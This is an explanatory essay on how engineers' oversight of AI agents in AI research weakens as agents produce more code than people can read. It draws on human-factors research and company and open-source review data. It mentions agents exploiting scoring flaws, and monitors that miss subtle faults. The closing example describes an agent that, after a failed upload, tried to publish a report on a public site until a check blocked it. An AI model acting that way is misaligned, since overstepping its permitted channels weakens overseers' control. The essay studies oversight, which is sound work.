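# Limits of human oversight when engineers approve AI-generated work they lack the context to check

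## What is an engineer supposed to do when supervising automated research and development?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems, which includes choosing ideas, writing code, training and testing models, and interpreting the results. At the leading AI developers, a growing part of this work is now done by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. The engineers and researchers who used to do the work by hand increasingly act as supervisors, directing agents and approving what they produce. To approve an output is to let it take effect, for example by merging code, accepting a finding, or starting a training run.

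A supervisor's approval is useful only if they both know roughly what the agent did and can tell a good result from a bad one.

### One turn of the loop

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits AI R&D into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides much the same work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which experiments get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, and look for bugs and efficiency gains. When agents take on some of these steps and the result of one round feeds the next, the steps form an automated research and development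 loop, with people directing or approving some of them.

In this invented example, a team is training a language model, and a colleague has recently added 400 small files of maths tutoring transcripts to the training data to find out whether they help. The supervisor notices that the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. She asks an agent to speed up the data-loading code, which reads training examples from disk and passes them to the model in batches of 64. Here she *directs* the agent, which means she sets the goal and lets it choose the method.

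The old code reads the files one after another. If the last examples in a file don't fill a batch, it carries them into the first batch of the next file. The agent rewrites the code to load eight files at once, and the new code batches each file separately and discards the leftover examples. While the agent works, the supervisor can *watch* by reading its log or the code as it changes, or *intervene* by stopping it to ask what happens to the leftovers. She can also do neither and work on something else.

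The agent then runs the team's tests, which all pass because they use a single file of 640 examples that divides into exactly ten batches with none left over. It also runs a short trial of the training with the old code and the new, and finds that the new code loads data twice as fast while the model's error falls along almost the same curve. The agent reports these results in the summary of a pull request (a set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the shared code). Every statement in the summary is true, and the supervisor approves the change, which is then merged.

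A typical large file holds 10,000 examples, or 156 full batches with 16 left over, so the new code loses 0.16% of it. The tutoring files hold only 50 examples each, too few to fill a batch, so the new code discards all of them. With 1,000 large files in the dataset, the total loss is 36,000 examples out of 10.02 million, about 0.36%, and the error curve barely moves. A week later, another agent reports that the tutoring transcripts made no difference to the model and asks the supervisor to accept that finding too. The report's arithmetic is right, but the model never saw the transcripts because the new code had discarded them.

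The task is close to real work. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how much of the company's AI development its model Claude now does, describes a version of it. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People set the goal and the measures for this test in advance, so most of the human judgement goes into the checks. In an ordinary codebase, the checks are whatever earlier engineers happened to write. If nobody thought to test a property (here, that every example reaches the model), a violation will be caught only if someone reading the code thinks to look for it.

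### What counts as oversight

According to Chan and colleagues, people have oversight of the R&D process to the extent that they understand it and "exercise informed control over it in order to produce desired outputs", for instance by reviewing AI-generated outputs for errors. Control is informed only if it is based on that understanding. The supervisor in the example could have rejected the change with one click, but she didn't understand it well enough to see a reason to.

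Work on high-risk uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, makes a similar pairing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. It adds that intervening requires both the understanding to see that something needs doing and the power to do it. The paper warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. In the data-loading case, the illusion arises for a different reason, because the engineer has the means to intervene but lacks the understanding.

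Gaube and colleagues also separate real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, where someone looks at behaviour over a longer period and changes the system. For example, a teammate who counted every week how many examples from each source had reached the model would find the missing transcripts without reading the code change. Reading each change before approving it is one of several ways to oversee agents, but most arrangements at AI developers rely on it when they attach an engineer's name to a merge.

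Chan and colleagues then define three quantities. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight a process needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, including expertise and resources such as people's time and monitoring tools. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the demand and the oversight that people actually achieve. Capacity can go unused, as when a company employs engineers who would understand a change but skips the review because it costs money or because nobody bothers. Chan and colleagues leave open how much oversight is enough, since different actors would trade safety against speed differently. They ask whether automation raises or lowers each quantity and propose metrics for finding out.

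Automation could narrow the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight available. When agents write the code and run the experiments, researchers have more time for oversight. Agents also leave logs, written reasoning and other intermediate outputs, so an auditor has more evidence to check than with a human colleague. Companies can monitor agents continuously, which people would not tolerate for themselves. AI-based oversight tools might do some checks better or more cheaply than people. If agents come to make fewer errors than people, less oversight is needed.

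Automation could make oversight harder in more ways than it could make it easier. The results may be harder to understand, or the errors harder to notice. Companies may keep fewer researchers, which leaves fewer people to check the work and concentrates large decisions among them. Researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code they need to spot mistakes, and in practice they may just give an agent its instructions and not watch what it does. The need for oversight also grows if agents make more errors than people, exploit flaws in how their work is scored, or produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour for somebody to review. Faster progress also makes each decision more consequential.

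These arguments about mechanisms don't settle which list outweighs the other. Chan and colleagues say there is little data on questions such as how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. Several of the hopeful items also depend on the troubled ones. Freed time narrows the gap only if researchers spend it on oversight, and Chan and colleagues note that researchers could spend it on advancing capabilities instead. A complete log of the data-loading work would include the decision to discard leftovers, but it would help only a reader who knew that the decision mattered. The participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop leaned towards the pessimistic list. They thought close oversight of AI contributions was possible in principle, but that researchers already struggled to understand AI outputs fully. They expected automation and competition to leave fewer outputs that people can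 follow and less time to review them. The workshop took place in July 2025, so the participants' view was partly a forecast.

Programmers stopped reading machine code decades ago. They write in higher-level languages, a compiler translates, and the software still does roughly what they meant. Chan and colleagues cite this precedent as a reason automation might leave people with more control over complex systems, and Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI tools in research as no more exotic than compilers. The comparison fits some uses better than others. A compiler translates precise instructions by fixed rules, so the programmer's understanding of the source code carries over to the result. An agent asked to "make this faster" has to decide what must stay the same, because the supervisor has not specified it.

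### The level at which AI "leads"

How much a supervisor sees of such decisions depends on how the work is divided. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, breaks AI R&D into more than sixty tasks in six categories. It follows the model of a database that economists use to divide American jobs into tasks. One group of tasks, for example, is monitoring training runs, which involves watching a run in progress, catching problems as they emerge and recovering the run. The paper rates each task from 0 to 5 on how the work is divided.

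| Rating | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing | All of the work |
| 1 | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works as before |
| 2 | Assists, speeding up or improving parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks | Directs closely, makes the calls, stitches the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course, approves outputs |
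| 5 | Works autonomously from end to end | Little or nothing |

The right-hand column lists "Reviews everything" only at level 2. At level 3 the person still has to fit the pieces together, which is hard to do without learning something about them. Level 4 doesn't require the supervisor to learn anything about the work. A supervisor who never opened the code could ask for a faster data loader, glance at the progress, request a tidier summary and approve the result, and the task would count as level 4 just as it would if the supervisor understood every line.

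Epoch AI designed the scale to track automation, and it calls the ratings quite subjective. Anthropic now applies the scale to its own research, and Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of that work as of August 2026. This figure describes who does the work but doesn't measure how well the supervisors understand it, which limits what anyone can conclude from the scale about oversight.

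### Losing track, and lacking the background

People who study pilots and control-room operators have long used the term "situation awareness" for knowing what an automated system is doing. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is going on, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For the data loader, perception means noticing that the code has changed and that the new version discards leftovers. Comprehension means realising that this removes the tutoring transcripts. Projection means seeing that next week's comparison will find no effect, regardless of how useful the transcripts are.

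A supervisor can fail at the bottom level by *losing track*. Suppose she has five other agents running that afternoon and approves the data-loading change from its summary. When the finding about the transcripts arrives, she doesn't connect the two, because she barely remembers that anyone touched the loader. Anthropic quotes an anonymous employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one person's account, but it describes the condition fairly. Losing track matters most when the supervisor has to take over. Gaube and colleagues, citing Endsley, point out that a person who has to step in when an AI system fails needs enough situation awareness beforehand to do it safely.

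Now suppose instead that she has nothing else to do and reads every line. She sees the instruction that discards incomplete batches. She approves it anyway, because discarding an incomplete batch is an ordinary thing for such code to do and usually costs next to nothing. She knows exactly what happened and still can't judge it. What she is missing is *context*: the purpose of the work, the reasons behind it, the system it changes and what people tried before. To catch the fault she would have needed to know some of the following:

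- that some of the training files hold fewer than 64 examples;
- that those files are the tutoring transcripts, and that a colleague is waiting to learn whether they help;
- that the old code carried leftovers forward on purpose, and wasn't slow through carelessness;
- that a former teammate tried loading files in parallel last year and gave up because of the leftovers;
- that the test file happens to divide evenly into batches, so that the tests could not have exposed the problem.

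Almost any one of these would have made her ask a question, but they are all outside the code change, in the data directory, a colleague's plans, the memory of somebody who may have left, and a test file that nobody has opened for months.

Losing track and lacking context call for different remedies, although the two overlap somewhat because comprehension in Endsley's sense draws on background knowledge. A better display of what each agent is doing would help a supervisor who has lost track. It wouldn't help one who has already read the code but lacks the context to judge it.

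### Too difficult, or only unfamiliar

Nothing on that list is hard to understand. The colleague who collected the transcripts would probably have found the fault in a minute, and the supervisor would probably have found it in an afternoon with someone to ask. Other work is hard to judge because it is too difficult even for an expert with all the background. This might happen if automated research produced results in novel mathematics, a possibility that Chan and colleagues raise.

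Scalable oversight, the research field concerned with supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily evaluate unaided, began with the question of how people can supervise a system that is better than they are at a task. As a stand-in, researchers often study how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic gave this problem to a group of Claude agents. The score was the share a method recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. Anyone asked to approve their findings would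 therefore start without knowing what the agents had tried and why, in addition to any difficulty in understanding the findings themselves.

This section mainly concerns the more mundane limit, where a competent engineer could judge the work but lacks the time or background to do so. Delegation tends to create this situation. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, which the company explains partly by saying that people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar context in their heads at once. That difficulty is a good reason to give the job to an agent, but it also raises the question of whether the engineer had enough context to check each fix.

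She may not have needed to check each fix, because the errors fell by a factor of a thousand, which is persuasive evidence whether or not anyone understands the code. Relying on results will often be right, since checking a result can be far easier than producing it. But an outcome measure covers only what somebody chose to measure. In the data-loading example, the speed doubled and the error curve looked normal, and the supervisor would have had to know about 400 small files to think of measuring anything else.

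## How much AI-generated work do people still read?

The leading AI developers publish figures on how much their agents produce, how many run at once and how often people step in. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) reviewed the metrics that Anthropic and OpenAI publish and found none that addresses whether anybody understands the output. How much people read therefore has to be estimated from indirect evidence, and most of the detailed evidence comes from outside the companies where the question matters most.

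### Output at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

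In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks even that is somewhat high. But the raw line count may be more relevant to reviewers, because they have to read padding to recognize it, even though it adds nothing to what an engineer achieves.

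Suppose a team's reviewers can carefully read 3,000 lines of code a day. If the team merges 3,750 lines a day, they can read 80% of them. If output rises eightfold to 30,000 lines, they can read only 10%. Doubling their review hours would raise that to 20%, and they would have to read 24,000 lines a day to get back to 80%.

Reviewers can absorb some of the extra code because they write less themselves, which leaves more hours for reading, and because an agent can explain a change to them. Some code also needs less careful review, since a long file of generated tests carries less risk than a rewrite of the data loader. It's unclear whether these savings could add up to a factor of eight, but Anthropic's experience suggests that they haven't so far. The company reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck as its engineers push more code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads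 every proposed change before it can merge.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, covers research as well as code. Anthropic builds the index from internal work records, such as Slack messages, and it is the source of the figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts that share at under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is rated "collaborates" or above, though no measured area is fully autonomous. On Epoch AI's scale, ratings at those levels no longer imply that a person reviews everything. Some people surely still do, but the index doesn't measure how many.

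The ratings are also uncertain. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

In August about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Engineers also see work when they direct and approve it, so this ratio doesn't measure how much of the work people see. Anthropic built the monitoring to catch threats and worrying patterns of behaviour, so it probably wouldn't catch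 a data loader that silently drops 400 small files.

### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says its staff still choose what to research, which findings to act on, and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. These are all decisions about results, and a person can make them from a good summary.

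By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of agent activity each) for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Agents had worked more hours than people only since June, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours Everyday Than Human Researchers*. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) lists 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day by the time of the company's November update, up from 0.5.

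A researcher who spent the whole day watching agents would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work in August. At the later figure, they would have between ten and eleven minutes. This comparison is crude, since an agent can spend an hour on a change that takes a minute to read, but it does show that the average researcher can no longer watch all of their agents' work as it happens.

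By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. OpenAI's September count of concurrent sessions included sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its job. If the October count also includes them, a researcher with sixteen agents may be talking to far fewer than sixteen of them, and may never look at what some of the sub-agents do.

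### Why a falling intervention rate is ambiguous

Both companies report how often supervisors intervene in an agent's work. Bodkin and colleagues consider this rate the closest proxy for human understanding that the companies publish, because a supervisor who intervenes has at least looked at some of the work.

OpenAI's September figures are fairly reassuring because they suggest that people were still involved in long tasks. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Spider's Web's *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026), a Polish report on the announcement.

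People have since needed to step in less often. The November follow-up in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* series reports that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 13% in March, and 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23%. These are percentages of all attempted tasks, whereas the September figure was a percentage of successful ones, so the two can't be compared directly. Success rates also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded alone in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

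The rate at which Anthropic staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year, even on the most open-ended work. Anthropic concludes that Claude writes code that works.

A falling intervention rate may mean that agents have improved, but it may also mean that supervisors notice fewer faults. For example, agents might get 40 of 100 tasks wrong, and a supervisor might catch 30 of those and miss 10. A year later, her interventions have halved to 15 per 100 tasks. She misses only 5 faulty tasks if the agents now get 20 wrong, but 25 if they still get 40 wrong.

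Anthropic's success rate has the same problem. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, this rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The data-loading session described earlier would probably have counted as a success, since the tests passed, the supervisor approved the change and nobody corrected anything.

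Part of the fall surely reflects improvement in Claude. It has also become much better at tests without a supervisor, such as Anthropic's exercise in speeding up training code, and it would be odd if none of that carried over into daily work. How much of the fall this explains is unknown. Even a high rate of intervention wouldn't show that people read the code, because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, they can step in after a crash or an odd-looking result without having read any. Counting the faults found after approval would help to tell the two explanations apart, but neither company includes such a count in these figures.

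People still check some AI-generated work. Work that an agent appears to have finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI could only know this because people found some of those mistakes.

### What staff say

Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote in a personal statement on AI risk that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who said that staff have no real choice but to ask another copy of the company's Astra model to read the first copy's output. Roon thought this was a recent change, and that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code".

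In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, published a list of stages in the adoption of AI and placed Anthropic at the third, "pushing toward 4". Bodkin and colleagues summarise the third stage as an automated development process in which people intervene only in exceptional cases.

These remarks are anecdotes, and people who post about their jobs or write statements about AI risk aren't a random sample of staff. One researcher may never open the code while a colleague reads all of it. Still, the remarks come from people who can see what happens inside the companies, and they suggest that people read less of the work than they used to.

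### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues also measured review directly, using pull requests from 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that do AI development. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

They count a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted at least one formal review within eight weeks of its creation. As a rough measure of attention, they divide the number of human reviewers' comments on specific lines by the number of lines changed, using only pull requests that people reviewed. Older research they cite gives some reason to take participation in review seriously as a signal, since it found that participation predicts how many defects appear after release.

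Bodkin and colleagues sort the pull requests into three groups. The first group shows traces of AI use, such as a footer added by a coding agent, and the second shows none. The third comes from 42 accounts, which they call fleet operators, that each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter of the study. They define these accounts by volume alone and make no claim about whether AI wrote the code.

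| Pull requests | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.44 |
| Fleet operators | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.80 |

So people still review ordinary pull requests, but they write less about each line. Comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 level on pull requests without detected AI use and to 36% on those with it.

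The lower review rate for AI-written code, 71% against 79% for human-written code, depends on how one takes the average. The table pools all the pull requests, so a few very busy repositories weigh heavily in the result. When Bodkin and colleagues weight each repository by its number of core contributors instead, people reviewed 78% of both kinds in June 2026. The gap therefore seems to come from a limited number of high-volume projects and not from how a typical contributor's project reviews code.

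The evidence of a drop in review is stronger for the fleet operators, though the size of the drop is uncertain. Their review rate in June 2026 was 20%, or 44% when the comparison includes only repositories that were active throughout. Their share of merged pull requests grew from about 5% to 15% over the same period. Across all three groups, the monthly counts imply that the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026, and the growth of the fleet operators explains most of the fall.

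### Are reviewers paying less attention?

Growth in the amount of code could by itself account for roughly the whole drop in comments per line, which Bodkin and colleagues interpret as suggesting reduced attention. In their data, the median amount of code submitted per quarter among 337 regular contributors rose by 183%, to 2.83 times its earlier level. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, comments per line would have fallen to 1/2.83, or about 35%, of the earlier level. The observed levels are 36% and 46%.

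The match is only approximate, because the 183% is a median across individuals while the comment ratio combines everyone's pull requests. The monthly data provide a second check. In early 2024, the average reviewed pull request changed about 370 lines and received 1.45 comments. By June 2026, the averages were about 600 lines and 1.10 comments for pull requests without detected AI use, and about 770 lines and 1.11 comments for those with it. Reviewers therefore wrote about a quarter fewer comments per pull request, but comments per line fell mostly because pull requests got longer.

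Reviewers seem to give each pull request nearly as much attention as they used to, but that attention is spread over far more code, so "less attention" is a slightly misleading summary. The spreading could still make mistakes considerably harder to catch. A fault like the one in the data loader is a single line, and a reviewer's chance of noticing it depends on how carefully they read that line, not on how many comments they write in a month. But if much of the added code is routine, a good reviewer would be right to skim it.

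Comments are also a poor measure of reading, because a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave none. Outside the fleet accounts, people formally reviewed well over two-thirds of pull requests, but only 20–26% received any comment on a particular line, so most approvals don't show how closely anybody looked. An AI reviewer may also have dealt with the small problems before a person looked. Bodkin and colleagues track AI reviews separately but don't estimate how many human comments those reviews replace.

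The comparison between AI and non-AI code is even weaker. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026 and call this a minimum. OpenAI's command-line coding tool leaves no trace by default, and a common way of merging changes erases the traces that other tools leave. The "no detected AI use" group must therefore include a lot of AI-written code, which may be why comment rates fell in both groups.

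It is unclear how far these findings apply to Anthropic or OpenAI. Their internal code isn't public, their engineers know each other, and they may have stricter rules for what can merge. They also rely on AI far more heavily than these projects visibly do, so if review declines because of the volume of AI-generated code, the decline would probably be larger at these companies.

### A survey of ordinary software firms

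In a LeadDev survey on code review, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents…*). LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe and released the results in November 2026. Of the 377 respondents, 325 finished the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

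In the same survey, about 58% say they understand the intent of the code they review but not every detail, and another 11% say they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% are very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as changes written by people, and 18% say reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the architecture and how much else it could break.

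This fits the open-source data fairly well. People still open most changes, and many get a general idea of what the code is for. Two-thirds of respondents say that pull requests have become larger, which would also make close reading less likely. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that "people skim" because engineers have too much other work to read it all line by line.

CodeRabbit sells an alternative to human review, so it benefits from the finding that human reviewers can't keep up. The result that best supports its case is that 45% of respondents call review capacity the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The 82% figure supports it less, but respondents may have described their firm's policy more accurately than its practice. The answers are also mostly self-assessments, and people usually don't know when they have missed something in a change.

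### The pressure to cut review

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law explains why review attracts so much impatience once agents do the rest of the work. When one part of a job gets faster, the parts that don't will limit the total gain. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. In an invented project where review takes a fifth of the time, *p* is 0.8. Even if agents made everything else instantaneous, the project would finish at most five times as fast, because the review would still take as long as it always had.

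Suppose a project used to take ten days, eight of work and two of review. Halving the review would have saved one day out of ten, which hardly seems worth the risk. If agents now do the work in one day, the project takes three days, and halving the review saves one of the three. Making the agents twice as fast would save only half a day. A manager who wants to speed things up will therefore look at cutting the review, and the case for doing so will seem stronger as the agents get better.

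The example favors the reviewers because it assumes that the amount of code to read stays the same. In LeadDev's survey, half the respondents say that each developer opens at least 25% more pull requests than before their firm adopted AI tools, and more say that review has slowed down (38%) than sped up (25%).

Reviewing less code can be reasonable, because much of it carries little risk and reading it takes time away from the changes that matter. Gill told Kerner that CodeRabbit ships most of its own low-risk changes without human review and tracks the defects each engineer introduces. He said engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the privilege of skipping it until their record improves. This depends on knowing in advance which changes are risky. In the survey CodeRabbit sponsored, 68% of respondents say reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer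 scrutiny, and only 22% say their organisation tracks the defects that reach production.

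## Why do supervisors lose track of what agents are doing?

Engineers can lose track of what their agents are doing even when they have plenty of time. Psychologists identified most of the reasons decades ago by studying people who monitor automated factories and aircraft, and some of the same failures appear in recent data on coding agents.

### The job that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers of industrial plants automate everything they can, often because they regard people as unreliable. This leaves the operator mainly to watch the computer that controls the plant and take over if it fails. Bainbridge argued that only someone already running the plant can do this job properly.

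Part of Bainbridge's reasoning is that a person who controls a plant by hand knows more than the current readings. He has predicted what the process will do and decided how to respond, and this picture takes time to build. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching has no such picture when the alarm sounds, so he can either act at once on very little information or take the time to find out more.

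Even an operator whose attention never wandered could not fully check an automated system. Companies install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated those decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

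Engineers could often have written much of the code themselves, but they still have trouble keeping up with agents. Bainbridge thought that if a person has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Slowing agents down that much would remove much of the reason for using them.

### Watching instead of doing

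A programmer who writes a data loader herself has to decide how to handle leftover examples, and she'll probably remember next week what she chose. If an agent writes it, she may well see the line that handles them among hundreds of others, but she doesn't have to make the decision herself.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes recommendations or decisions from stored rules, and then made the system fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information about it, although wandering attention, misplaced trust or poorer feedback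 could also have caused it. Human-factors researchers call the resulting difficulty in responding to failures the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

Automation doesn't always reduce awareness, however. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, gave thirty people a simulated control task and varied which parts the computer did: monitoring, generating options, choosing one, or carrying it out. People performed best when the computer carried out the actions, as long as it worked. When it failed, people who had left the actions to the computer recovered worse. Yet when the computer chose the option, people had less work and better situation awareness, presumably because they had attention to spare. A coding agent nearly always carries out the actions, the condition in which people recovered worse from failures.

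Supervisors can also misunderstand what the automation is doing even while they watch it. Endsley gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees. An engineer makes a similar mistake if she believes an agent is working on a copy of a database when it is connected to the real one, and every command she reads will look fine to her.

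### Rare faults and long runs of success

Attention also fades with time. Bainbridge, citing experiments from around 1950, wrote that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens. She concluded that people can't do the basic job of monitoring for unlikely faults, so an alarm has to do it. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write readings in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

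A complacent supervisor, unlike one whose attention has faded, is able to check the work but has stopped because the system has been right so often. This is sensible up to a point. If an agent makes one serious mistake in 500 changes and each change takes a minute to check, she would spend more than eight hours checking for each mistake she found. That is worthwhile only if the mistake would do more harm than losing a day's work. But she doesn't know in advance how much harm it would do, and she can learn little about that from a long run of good results.

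Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced complacency in the laboratory. In four half-hour sessions, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing what it had missed.

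When the researchers took away the steering and fuel tasks, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference. So complacency in this experiment depended on having other work to do. An engineer who only watched a single agent might notice most of what went wrong, but she would save little time by delegating. The result for changing reliability is more encouraging. Agents are much better at some research tasks than others, as OpenAI's success rates show, and a supervisor who regularly sees them fail may stay more alert than one whose agents fail once a month.

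Automation bias goes a step beyond complacency in that the supervisor accepts the system's output in place of her own check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. A supervisor who took either shortcut would have approved the faulty data loader.

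### What differs in a codebase

A pilot whose automation fails may have seconds to respond, but an engineer can usually pause an agent for as long as she needs. The slow decisions that Endsley and Kiris measured are therefore less serious for her. Bainbridge thought that where a process is simple and cheap to shut down, the straightforward solution is to shut it down automatically.

Agents also leave a record of what they did, and most of their actions can be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions that agents took through the company's public API and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. This figure is approximate because Claude classified the actions, often without seeing the wider system in which the agent worked. It also doesn't measure the consequences of reversible actions. For example, an engineer can restore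 the old data loader in a minute, but by then her colleague may have given up on the tutoring transcripts.

The record helps only people who read it. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as long, dense and spread over components that may change or disappear, and they say it can be impossible in practice to answer questions such as why an agent changed its plan. Engineers may fail to take in the record, much as the operators copied down numbers without taking them in, and engineers don't even have to do the copying.

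The engineer's job is also harder than a plant operator's because an agent's task is different every time, so she has to work out what to watch before she can watch it. A plant operator has a fixed set of instruments, many with a known safe range, and knows roughly what a failure would look like. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026), an opinion article on automated laboratories, summarises a similar, more recent argument by Endsley that as AI systems become more capable and adaptive, people find it harder to understand their behaviour and limitations, but still have to step in when something goes wrong.

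Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. A controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault holds the readings steady until the fault is too large to correct. Agents do something similar when they work around an obstacle. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which an upload of a report to an internal drive failed. Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked it. If the report had been published there, a supervisor who glanced at the outcome might have seen only that it was online.

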